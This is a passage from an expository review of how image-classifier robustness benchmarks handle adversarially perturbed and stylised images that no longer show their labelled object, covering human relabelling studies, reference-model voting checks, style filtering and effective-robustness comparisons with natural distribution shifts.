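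A third option is to track the model's probabilities. *Is it the model or the metric* (Lyu, Jin and Das, 2024) found that deepfake detectors with similar robust accuracy can differ in how much their output probabilities change under perturbation. If a detector's probability for the right answer falls from 99% to 51%, its accuracy stays the same, although a slightly stronger perturbation might change the answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against using probabilities because networks differ in calibration, meaning how closely their probabilities match how often they are right.

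None of these measures can identify damaged images, because every change in output counts as a fault. Scoring without labels avoids errors in the labels of the clean images, but it still relies on the object being recognisable after the perturbation. People can check this, and so can a reference model of the kind used to calculate foundation model-oriented robustness.

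## Do people still see the original object?

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench mislabels 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, its developers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report the results of looking at those images themselves to see how many still showed what their labels said.

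### Relabelling the failures

Three members of the team labelled all 2,629 attacked images at their own pace, choosing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. After labelling each image, they saw its clean version and labelled that too. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

On average, the three people gave the original label to 63.7% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44.1%. The team reports that people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If that figure is relative, people labelled about 85% of the clean versions correctly; if it is in percentage points, they labelled about 89% correctly. The attack clearly made the images harder for people to label, although some were already hard before the attack.

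The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, or damaged. The team required high confidence from a lone correct rater because people who were unsure were often right anyway. Some lucky guesses still pass, since four raters guessing at random among ten classes would produce at least two correct labels about 5% of the time.

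The team calls 39% of the 727 images deceptive, meaning the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one, a horse now looks like a dog. The other 61% are ambiguous and show no clear object. Deceptive images are better evidence of damage because people would rarely agree on the network's wrong answer by chance. An ambiguous image may just be a poor photograph, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

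The attack cannot have caused all 2,629 failures. The model's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it had already mislabelled 632 of these images before the attack. AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged, in which case the raters saw the same picture twice. The count of 727 may include some of these images, so the attack itself damaged between 95 and 727 of the 1,997 images whose predictions it flipped. The number is probably much closer to 727, because people recognised most of the clean versions.

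### What the damaged images do to the scores

The team recalculated its results without the 727 damaged images.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The model's score rises because its 7,371 correct answers are now divided by 9,273. Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, so to calculate the human figures, the team assumed that people would get all of them right too and added the average number of correct human answers on the rest. It presents these figures as upper bounds. They don't measure how well people would do under an attack designed to fool people, because AutoAttack optimised these images against the network.

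Removing the damaged images hardly changes the gap between the model and people, which is 16.8 points on all images and 17.0 on the valid ones. Damage helps explain why people score below 100% on this benchmark, but not why the model scores below people, so most of that gap still comes from the model misclassifying valid images.

The team also audited only the model's failures. If 5% of the 7,371 successes were damaged as well, removing them would lower the model's score from 79.49% to 78.6%. The whole gain would disappear only if damage were as common among the successes as among the failures (about 28%), which seems unlikely.

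The team's estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, is close to the limit it had predicted for networks. To make that prediction, the team trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a curve to their results. Extended to unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data, the curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. The match is suggestive but less exact than these figures imply. A second formula fitted by the team has a slightly higher minimum loss, 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87% under the team's own conversion. The human figure also comes from images made to fool one particular network, and a better network would have produced different images.

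For the same reason, the 727 images are not a list that other researchers can delete from CIFAR-10.

The raters are the study's main weakness. There were only three, all from the group that built the model. They knew they were looking at perturbed images, all of which the model had got wrong, and the web page showed their score and how often they agreed with the model. This feedback could teach a rater to correct for the attack, which would make the count of damaged images too low. The team acknowledges the small number of raters and has put some of the images in an online quiz so that others can label them.

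### Why attacks on robust models change what people see

An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that people don't notice, so an attack can change its answer without visibly changing the object. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on those patterns, so an attack has to change the features the network still uses, such as outlines, parts and larger areas of colour. People rely on these features too, so a successful attack on an adversarially trained network is more likely to visibly change the object.

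Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether people still see the original object using four versions of ResNet-50. One was trained normally and the other three adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers attacked each network on ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal, then showed the altered photographs to 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of the nine animal names.

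Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3 affected them greatly. At an attack budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. The perturbations therefore added features of another animal as well as blurring the original one.

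An ℓ2 budget of 30 is large for a robustness test. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it changes every colour value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, five times the usual ImageNet limit. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many images an ordinary ImageNet benchmark damages. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that human recognition withstands random changes of up to 30, and attacks of the same size designed against the ordinary network had almost no effect on what people saw, so the size of the change does not explain why people were misled.

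Adversarial training with a larger budget did not always make attacks on a network more disruptive to people. At the same attack size, attacks on the network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted human answers less than attacks on the one trained at 3. Disrupting people's answers also typically took about twice the perturbation needed to disrupt a second robust network, trained in the same way, to the same degree. At some attack sizes, therefore, a robust network often fails on animals that people can still name.

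Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that perturbations can also contain features people recognise, once those from many networks are averaged. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using 270 networks and ten noisy copies of each photograph per network, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. People who saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast adjusted, picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy. A perturbation from a single network looked like noise. The features are much fainter in an attacked photograph, so people may not notice them there.

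According to Menn and colleagues, attacks designed to cause any wrong answer mostly add a negative of the object's own features to the photograph, which lowers the object's contrast, while attacks designed to produce a particular class mostly add features of that class. The lower contrast could explain the ambiguous images in the Livermore study, and the added features could explain the deceptive ones, though nobody has tested this.

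If attacks on robust models do change images more visibly, damaged images will make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve. An evaluator who finds the attacked images of an ordinary network intact cannot assume that the same attack budget will leave images intact for the most robust model on the leaderboard.

### Earlier studies asked different questions

Human studies of attacked images are nearly as old as the attacks, but their results are hard to compare because the participants had different tasks. In early work on handwritten digits, 349 people recruited online correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% when an attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. An evaluator who hadn't tested the unaltered digits might have blamed the attack for all the errors at the lower level of change, although about half of them would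 have happened anyway.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks designed for networks could mislead people at all. They attacked ten networks at once, most of them standard designs, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The perturbations were easy to see on the screen at ε = 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

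Most participants were less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones (29 of 35 for pets, for example). The perturbation may have made the picture harder to see. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but destroyed its alignment with the photograph. People were more accurate on these images than on the attacked ones. In another condition, neither answer was right (for example, cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane), and people chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance.

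These errors do not show that the images were damaged. Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations that they judged too small to change how someone with unlimited time would classify the image, and invited readers to check this against the printed examples. They also recognised that this argument would not work for a stronger attack. If people still gave the wrong answer after looking for as long as they liked, a researcher could no longer use human labels to show that they were mistaken, because the image's label would have changed. A check for damage therefore has to treat the answer people give after careful viewing as correct.

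Stock and Cisse instead asked workers to judge the new label a network gave each attacked photograph, not the old one. The workers agreed with 22.01% of the new labels, but we can't use this figure to estimate how many images the attack damaged. Both labels can fit, as with the jeep that the network called an ambulance. If a worker rejects the new label, the original object may still have become unrecognisable. Redgrave and Czajka's survey doesn't provide an estimate either, because its participants looked for perturbations and did not name objects.

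### Labelling the original and the copy

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, built the check for damage into the test itself because their attack can change the shape, position or colour of whole objects. The attack alters the activations inside BigGAN, an image-generating network, instead of editing pixels directly. It continues until the resulting image makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer.

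Five judges labelled the images in two stages. First they saw the unperturbed picture with its intended label, and the researchers discarded the picture if a majority said that it didn't match. If it passed, the perturbed version appeared beside it, and the judges who had accepted the original voted again. At each stage they chose the best of four descriptions:

- the image shows the named class
- it shows something else
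- it is unclear what it shows
- it shows nothing meaningful

In the first stage of a typical experiment, the judges labelled 192 unperturbed images and rejected 53 of them (28%) because BigGAN had failed to generate the intended object. An evaluator who checked only the perturbed versions would have wrongly blamed the attack for many of these failures.

At the second stage, Dunn and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the perturbation had changed the image's true class. They report that the method worked on over 80% of the images when it could alter every layer of the generator. If they applied this rule to that figure, the judges must have rejected fewer than a fifth of the perturbed images in that condition.

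Changes to the generator's first six layers, which control large features such as an object's shape, misled adversarially trained classifiers much more easily than ordinary ones. The average change needed was 29 or 33 for the two adversarially trained networks, compared with 89 and 97 for the two ordinary ones. The judges' check let the researchers trust this surprising result, because a critic could otherwise have argued that the larger changes had replaced the object.

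The alternative to human labels is to cap the size of the perturbation and assume that every image below the cap still shows the original object. Dunn and colleagues found that a low cap excludes most changes of class but also misses real weaknesses, because it excludes many larger changes that leave the object recognisable. Raising the cap exposes those weaknesses but lets in more images that no longer show the original object. In their view, the only ways to avoid mislabelled images entirely are to have people check the images or to allow only changes that could never alter the class, which rules out most of the interesting ones. A sensible compromise is to have people label a sample at several perturbation sizes and set the cap where loss of the original object starts to become common.

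The two-stage procedure probably underestimates damage, because the judges know the expected label, have just agreed with it, and can still see the original while they judge the copy. Someone who has just seen a spaniel may find traces of it in a picture that would otherwise look like a cushion. The Livermore team showed the attacked version first and didn't name the label, which is a stricter test of whether the object is still recognisable.

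### Designing a check

The five studies differ in what they asked people to do and in how they used clean images.

| Study | Raters | Possible answers | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 3 people and GPT-4 | Ten classes, with confidence | People labelled them after the attacked versions |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 people | Nine classes | Mixed in as reference trials |
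| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | Two classes | Mixed in as a separate condition |
| Dunn and colleagues | 5 judges | Four descriptions | Judges labelled them first |
| Stock and Cisse | 5 people per image | Yes or no to the network's label | Separate study of the network's errors |

**Control trials.** People make mistakes on clean images too, so the raters should label some without knowing which they are. No rater should see the clean version of a photograph before its perturbed copy. Gaziv and colleagues put ten clean photographs among the 100 main trials of each session, after ten more for practice. They also included ten pictures of plain blue circles and triangles, which anyone paying attention would get right. Errors on those gave each person's lapse rate λ, the share of trials on which the person answers at random. If there are k possible answers, the observed accuracy p can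 be corrected with

p_corrected = (p − λ/k) / (1 − λ)

For example, a participant who loses attention on 10% of trials, guesses at random among nine options on those trials, and scores 85% overall would score about 93% with full attention. Without the correction, an evaluator would attribute some errors caused by inattention to damage to the images.

Raters judging whether a label still applies should be able to look at the image for as long as they want. Brief viewing is useful for comparing people with networks, but it can make intact images look damaged. Gaziv and colleagues found that their results barely changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the disruption did not depend on an extremely short glimpse. However, a careful observer would take much longer than 800 milliseconds over a doubtful picture.

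If raters have to pick a class, some will guess correctly even when the object is no longer recognisable, and with two classes half of all guesses will be right. Dunn and colleagues' "unclear" option reduces this problem, and a confidence rating helps identify the remaining guesses. The options also need to be as specific as the labels in the test. Elsayed and colleagues merged ImageNet's dog breeds into a single class because most people can't tell them apart. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the answer "dog" doesn't show whether an attack has turned one breed into another. A test with 1,000 fine-grained classes needs raters who know them, or example pictures for comparison.

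**Agreement between raters.** Several people should label each image, and the evaluator should choose the rule for combining their answers before seeing the results, because the choice can change the measured error substantially. Stock and Cisse required approval from four out of five workers, which gave their network an error of 9.47% on clean images. Requiring all five would have given 13.7%. An evaluator should report the result under more than one rule, along with how often the raters disagreed.

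**Stylised images.** People need to label a stylised set only once, so this check takes much less work than it does for direct attacks. The evaluator would show different people the same photographs at style strengths of α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and record how often they name the object at each strength. The shape-bias score in the existing cue-conflict results excludes images that people could not recognise by either cue, so those results cannot replace this test.

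Raters should see perturbed images that the model got right mixed with those it got wrong, without knowing which is which. This keeps them from expecting damage in every picture and lets the evaluator measure damage among the successes. A random sample of the successes is enough. If people found no damaged images among 300 of the Livermore model's 7,371 successes, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the true share of damaged images was below about 1%, or 74 images. With five raters per image, that would take 1,500 labels, fewer than each member of the Livermore team produced alone.

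## Can another model check that the object is still there?

Some shifted test sets are too large for people to check. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) presents about 2.86 million stylised images. At ten seconds per image, one person would need nearly 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to look at each image once. Adversarial sets are usually smaller, but every tested model needs a new one. A program that could check the images would save most of this work.

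Automated checks have been only moderately good substitutes for people. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio, 2022) compared two automated validators with 220 human assessors, using inputs from five test generators on three classification tasks. The validators matched the assessors' verdicts with 78% accuracy and had more trouble with feature-rich datasets. They accepted 84% of the inputs as valid, meaning recognisable as the kind of thing the classifier is meant to handle, but some inputs no longer had the expected label. A handwritten 1 that has turned into a clear 7 would pass such a check. The program therefore has to look for the clean label, not just a recognisable object.

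### A vote among three models

In *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) build this check into their search for difficult images. They alter each photograph step by step to mislead the tested model, and stop when at least two of three reference models no longer give the original photograph's label. The reference models are CLIP and CoCa, which both learned from images paired with text, and ConvNeXt-T-CvSt, an adversarially trained classifier from RobustBench.

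The alterations come from VQGAN, a network that encodes an image as a compact set of numbers and can decode those numbers back into an image. For each photograph x with clean label y, the program works as follows:

1. It changes the encoded image slightly, in the direction that raises the tested model's loss on y, and decodes the result.
2. The three reference models classify the new image.
3. If at least two of them answer y, the program keeps the new image and continues from there, for up to 50 steps.
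4. If fewer than two answer y, the program goes back to the last image that passed and stops.

The search therefore maximises L(f(x̂), y) over images x̂, subject to h(x̂) = y, where h is the majority vote. The vote replaces a perturbation budget, so colours, textures and even shapes can change a good deal, provided that the reference models still recognise the object.

Zhang and colleagues then divide the tested model's accuracy on the altered images by its clean accuracy:

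foundation model-oriented robustness = 100 × perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy

The table gives some of the ImageNet results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.26% | 30.59% | 40.11 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 76.24% | 30.55% | 40.07 |
| ViT | 82.40% | 39.57% | 48.02 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.05% | 45.44% | 55.38 |
| Swin | 81.67% | 54.93% | 67.26 |

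Swin and ViT differ by less than a point on clean images but by 15 points on the altered ones. Training on Stylized-ImageNet did not change the score, although it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.20% to 45.19%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such training methods fit fixed benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that changes optimised against the model are harder to resist than corruptions chosen independently of it.

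Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test with four other image generators. ResNet-50's score stayed between 39.7 and 42.5, and the three best training methods kept their order. The results therefore depend little on the generator. However, the images' validity depends on the reference models, which this experiment did not vary.

The paper reports no test in which people named the objects in the generated images. It notes that some of the images look unnatural, since realism was not an aim, and that people could cast the votes instead of the models, though more slowly. Without human labels, the only evidence that ResNet-50's 45.7-point fall consists of genuine misclassifications is that the reference models classified the same images correctly.

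### When the reference model is the one that fails

A reference model may reject an image because the object has gone or because the model itself is fragile. Rejections of the second kind can raise the tested model's score. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on nine classes of ImageNet photographs, using steps 100 times their usual size. The reference model, CLIP, rejected 52% of the altered primate images, compared with 4% to 23% in the other classes. On the images that passed, ResNet-18 scored 62 for primates and between 18 and 45 for the other classes. Zhang and colleagues think CLIP could recognise only the easier primate images, which were also easy for ResNet-18.

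Unaltered photographs may also have raised the primate score. When an image fails the vote at the first step, the published algorithm puts the clean photograph into the test set. Zhang and colleagues define perturbed accuracy over only the images that the program altered successfully, which would exclude these photographs. If they were counted anyway, they would supply about 50 of the 60 percentage points in ResNet-18's primate accuracy. Under either explanation, the score rose because the reference model failed.

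With the usual small steps, every image passed the first vote and the primate score fell to 27, in line with the other classes. However, the alterations still stop when the reference models fail. If those models fail on one photograph after five steps and on another after 50, the tested model gets a much less altered version of the first. The fragility of the reference models then makes some images easier instead of removing them.

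Another experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 images with a single gradient-sign step and then ran their generator as usual. They argue that a misled CLIP would have stopped the process early and left easy images with high scores. The score did rise, from 57.80 to 65.79, as they would expect if CLIP had been misled, but they describe the effect as slight and conclude that CLIP withstood the attack.

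A tested model has an advantage if it makes the same mistakes as the reference models, because an alteration that misleads it is likely to mislead them too and end the search. The size of the advantage depends on how similar the models are. On CIFAR-10, images made to fool an ordinary network reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4% relative to its clean accuracy, while images made to fool the adversarially trained network itself reduced it by 34%.

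The test also accepts only images that the majority vote labels correctly, so no tested model can score higher than the vote. Zhang and colleagues interpret the scores as showing a gap between ordinary models and foundation models. If an evaluator instead searched for images that mislead CLIP and kept those that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, CLIP would score lower than ResNet-50.

An invented example shows how filtering can overcorrect. Suppose a test set has 1,000 perturbed images, of which 100 are damaged, 600 are intact and easy, and 300 are intact but hard. The tested model gives the clean label to 420 of the easy images, 30 of the hard ones and none of the damaged ones. Its accuracy is 45% on the whole set and 50% on the intact images. If a reference model rejects all the damaged images but also half of the hard ones, including 15 that the tested model got right, the filtered accuracy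 is 435/750, or 58%. That is eight points above the accuracy on intact images, whereas the unfiltered figure was five points below it.

### Removing styles that ruin photographs

Mussard and colleagues filtered the styles before making most of their images. *Stylized Meta-Album* applies 20 styles to photographs from 12 collections, including birds, aircraft, plant diseases and satellite pictures. The team began with 50 search terms, such as "fauvism painting" and "thunder", and downloaded 100 style images for each.

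People then checked 200 of these style images. The team used AdaIN to apply each one to 20 photographs and marked the style image as bad if even one of the 20 results was unrecognisable. The team then trained a simple classifier on these labels to sort the remaining style images by their VGG-19 features. It kept the 40 best images for each style and then selected 20 styles.

About 4,000 stylised pictures were therefore used to represent 2.86 million. A style image that ruins one photograph in ten would still pass the rule about 12% of the time. The sorting classifier also receives no information about the photograph, although a pattern that hides a small bird may leave an aeroplane clear. If only 1% of the final images were damaged, that would be nearly 29,000 images.

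The team also calculated a fidelity score, which is the following ratio averaged over many trials:

fidelity = accuracy on stylised images / accuracy on original images

Each of 100 trials used three styles and three classes. The pretrained network EfficientNetV2 turned the images into features, and a linear classifier learned to separate the classes. All 20 styles the team kept scored above 0.8.

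According to the paper's appendix, Mussard and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on stylised images, and trained a separate classifier on the originals for comparison. The fidelity score is therefore a retraining control, like training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, and measures how much information about the class survives. If the classifier had learned from photographs, a low score could have meant instead that the network was fragile.

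A classifier can still score 0.8 while failing to recognise many of the stylised images. With three classes, guessing is right about 33% of the time. If the classifier scored 95% on the originals, it would need 76% on the stylised images to score 0.8, and it could reach that by recognising 64% of them and guessing the rest. The score is also weaker evidence if the classes come from different collections, because a classifier that can tell a dog from a satellite picture may be unable to tell two breeds of dog apart.

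It is also unclear how the team paired styles with classes. If each class had its own style in a trial, the classifier could have learned to recognise the style instead of the object. Random pairing, as in Stylized-ImageNet, avoids this problem.

The paper's main text presents the high scores as confirmation that the earlier filtering worked, but the appendix describes using them to choose the best 20 of 25 styles. Scores used to select the styles are not independent evidence that the selection was good.

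### Practice with the shifted images

In *Arbitrary Style Transfer via Multi-Adaptation Network*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2020) used a VGG-19 classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to measure how well style transfer preserves content. They tested it on 1,000 stylised images per method, made from photographs in five classes. Accuracy was 42.0% for AdaIN and 22.8% for WCT, a method that also matches the correlations between channels. The errors could mean that the objects were lost or that the classifier copes badly with unfamiliar textures. *Stylized Meta-Album* also uses AdaIN, but its classifier was trained on stylised images and kept more than 80% of its original accuracy. The two tests used different classes and styles, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much training on stylised images matters.

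Deng and colleagues also asked 30 people which of two stylised pictures better preserved the structure of the photograph. People clearly preferred the team's own method to WCT but rated it about level with AdaIN, while its classifier score was 12 points above WCT's and 7 below AdaIN's. The classifier scores therefore roughly agreed with people's preferences on the larger difference between methods. Because people compared pictures rather than naming objects, their votes don't show how many objects had become unrecognisable.

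Mussard and colleagues' experiments on birds give a cleaner comparison because the test images stay the same. A network trained on birds in an "arts and crafts" style correctly labelled 40% of birds in a "dawn" style. When training also included unlabelled images in the "dawn" style, accuracy rose to 87%. Across 25 pairs of styles, average accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. An evaluator who used the first network as a reference model would have rejected many images that still contained enough information to identify the bird.

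A retraining control prevents this kind of unfamiliarity from being mistaken for damage. But it may miss real damage, because a network can learn cues that people don't notice. If stylisation blurred every object beyond recognition but left its average brightness unchanged, a network could still separate polar bears from black bears.

The problem is worse with adversarial images because the attack uses the clean label y to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal y. If the perturbation adds a negative of the object's features, as Menn and colleagues often found, a network trained on such images could learn to recognise the object from that negative, even if a person could no longer see the object.

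Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images made with their generator. It correctly labelled about 78% of the images made against an ordinary network, compared with 55% for the ordinary network itself. Many of those images must therefore carry information about the label, but some of that information may come from the alteration itself, which is a weakness if we treat the experiment as a retraining control.

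| Automatic check | Can reject intact images if | Can accept damaged images if | Can judge single images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on photographs | The shift is unfamiliar to it | Background or leftover texture suggests the label | Yes, but unreliably |
| Vote of reference models | Most of the models share a weakness | Most of them use cues that people miss | Yes |
| Classifier retrained on shifted images | It has too few images to learn from | It learns hidden cues, or the perturbation reveals the label | Its average is more reliable |

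### Do multimodal models agree with people?

A multimodal model takes both pictures and text, so an evaluator can ask it what an image shows. In the Livermore study, GPT-4 recognised fewer of the attacked images than people did, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Later models also have trouble with ordinary photographs when they must use ImageNet's classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet images and tested five multimodal models against the new labels. GPT-4o scored 82.4% and Qwen3-VL 76.7%, compared with 90.0% for the best classifier trained on ImageNet. GPT-4o scored 86.1% on the 16,177 images whose original label people had confirmed as the only correct one, so as a reference model it would have rejected about 14% of them before anyone had perturbed them. Stronger models than GPT-4o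 are now available, but an evaluator would have to run the same test on clean images before relying on one.

The score also depends on how the evaluator asks the question. Qwen3-VL scored 71.4% when it had to pick from a list of 1,000 class names, and 76.7% when it answered freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest class. Models did better with only four options, but their accuracy fell by 10 to 15% when the wrong options were easy to confuse with the right one. An evaluator could instead ask whether the image shows a dog, but naming the expected label may encourage the model to agree.

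Some disagreements come from mistakes in the human labels. Kisel and colleagues asked people to review images where GPT-4o's answer had contradicted the new labels. For about half of the disputed images with a single label, the reviewers either replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it.

Agreement rates are higher in some related tasks. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a multimodal model and human annotators agreed 98% of the time, in a sample of 100, on whether a generated image showed the right target. *VRIQ* (2026) reports 92.8% agreement between people and GPT-5.2 over 1,045 judgements, but GPT-5.2 assessed written descriptions of pictures. Neither test used pictures altered to mislead a classifier.

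A high rate of agreement can also hide a useless check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 perturbed images are damaged. A program that calls every image intact agrees with people on 95% of them and finds no damage at all. Another program could agree on 98% and still miss 20 of the 50 damaged images. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The program that always answers "intact" has a κ of 0.

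*Order Is Not Layout* (2026) used κ to choose a model for judging generated images. On 2,400 outputs labelled by experts, κ ranged from 0.47 for the worst of four models to 0.81 for the best, Qwen3-VL-8B. Evaluators therefore can't assume that one multimodal model will judge images as well as another.

Multimodal models such as LLaVA can also be attacked. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows a photograph of a baseball player that was adversarially perturbed at ε = 4/255. LLaVA, using CLIP's standard image encoder, described it as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. That perturbation was designed to fool LLaVA itself. When a multimodal model is used only as a reference, the perturbations are designed to fool the tested classifier, so they should mislead the multimodal model less often unless the two share an image encoder.

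### Letting people check the rejected images

An evaluator can also use automatic measures to decide which images people should look at. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of how much an image has changed with a limited number of human verdicts. It uses active learning, in which people label the images that should improve the program's predictions most. The program's average accuracy was at least 12.9% better than the baseline methods'.

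Checking a random sample of the rejected images by hand can correct the bias in the invented example above. Suppose people examine 100 of the 250 images that the reference model rejected and find 60 intact, of which the tested model labelled six correctly. The evaluator can estimate that 150 of the 250 rejected images were intact and that the tested model got 15 of them right. Adding these to the accepted images gives 450 correct answers on 900 intact images, or 50%, which is the true figure. People should check a sample of the accepted images as well, because a real reference model would probably let some damaged ones through.

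## Do results on synthetic shifts predict results on natural ones?

A model's score on a stylised or adversarial test may be a poor guide to how it handles new, unaltered photographs, even if every error on the test is a genuine misclassification. Taori and colleagues checked this by running 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions that included both synthetic and natural shifts, a comparison about 100 times larger than earlier ones. They found that models made robust to synthetic shifts were often little or no more robust to natural ones.

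### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

Models that are more accurate on clean images tend to do better on every test set, whether its images are blurred, stylised or newly photographed. Two tests can therefore rank models in much the same order even if neither adds anything to what clean accuracy already predicts. To allow for this, Taori and colleagues first worked out how accurate an ordinary model should be under each shift, given its clean accuracy.

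They used 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without extra data or any special effort to make them robust. One of the natural test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating the collection of the original test set. The standard models' accuracy on ImageNet predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this kind of prediction:

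ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy under shift that the standard models' trend predicts. Taori and colleagues fitted the trend as a straight line after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to gains near 0% or 100%. For ImageNetV2, the published scores imply a line of roughly

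log(β/(1 − β)) = 0.92 · log(x/(1 − x)) − 0.49

where x is the accuracy on ImageNet.

For example, EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet, so log(x/(1 − x)) is 2.02, the right-hand side is 1.37, and β is about 79.7%. The network scores 80.9% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is about 1.1 points. It loses 7.5 points on the new photographs, while a standard model of the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to lose 8.6.

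A model can beat its prediction and still be worse than the model it was meant to improve. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ directly with the original f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

On one set of video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s beat the accuracy predicted from their clean accuracy by 4.3 points on average, but were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy, which lowered the prediction.

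### How well the synthetic tests predicted

The study covers seven natural shifts. Four are sets of new images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. Two more use the same videos but count a model as wrong if it mislabels any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The last is ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

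Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness on every synthetic and natural shift. They correlated the synthetic results with the natural ones across the models that had extra training data or a treatment intended to make them robust. The table gives the correlations for the average of all corruptions, the average of four projected gradient descent attacks with small perturbations, and Stylized-ImageNet.

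| Natural shift | Corruptions | Attacks | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-Vid, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| YouTube-BB, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-Vid, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| YouTube-BB, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

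Stylized-ImageNet is a weak predictor throughout. Its highest correlation, 0.44, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models. Results under attack predict almost nothing about results on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, but they predict results on the worst-frame tests well. Those tests resemble an attack, since both look for the image a model handles worst among many nearly identical ones.

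Sampling error may explain some of the low correlations. The models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points, and Feuer and colleagues give a margin of error of up to one point for accuracy on that set. But sampling error can't be the main explanation, because the correlations are also low on ImageNet-R (0.35 for corruptions and 0.30 for attacks), where effective robustness reaches 29 points.

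A reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper objected that its experiments relied mostly on ImageNet. This is a fair limit on the conclusion, though most of the synthetic tests discussed here also come from ImageNet. The strong linear relationships in OODRobustBench are between robust accuracy on original images and robust accuracy on shifted ones, so they do not contradict the result.

### Models trained on captioned images

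In 2022, Feuer and colleagues extended the comparison to CLIP and similar models. They averaged each model's accuracy over five natural test sets and, separately, over two versions of ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, then divided each average by the model's clean accuracy. They counted a model as robust if its clean accuracy was at least 75% and it kept at least 90% of that accuracy.

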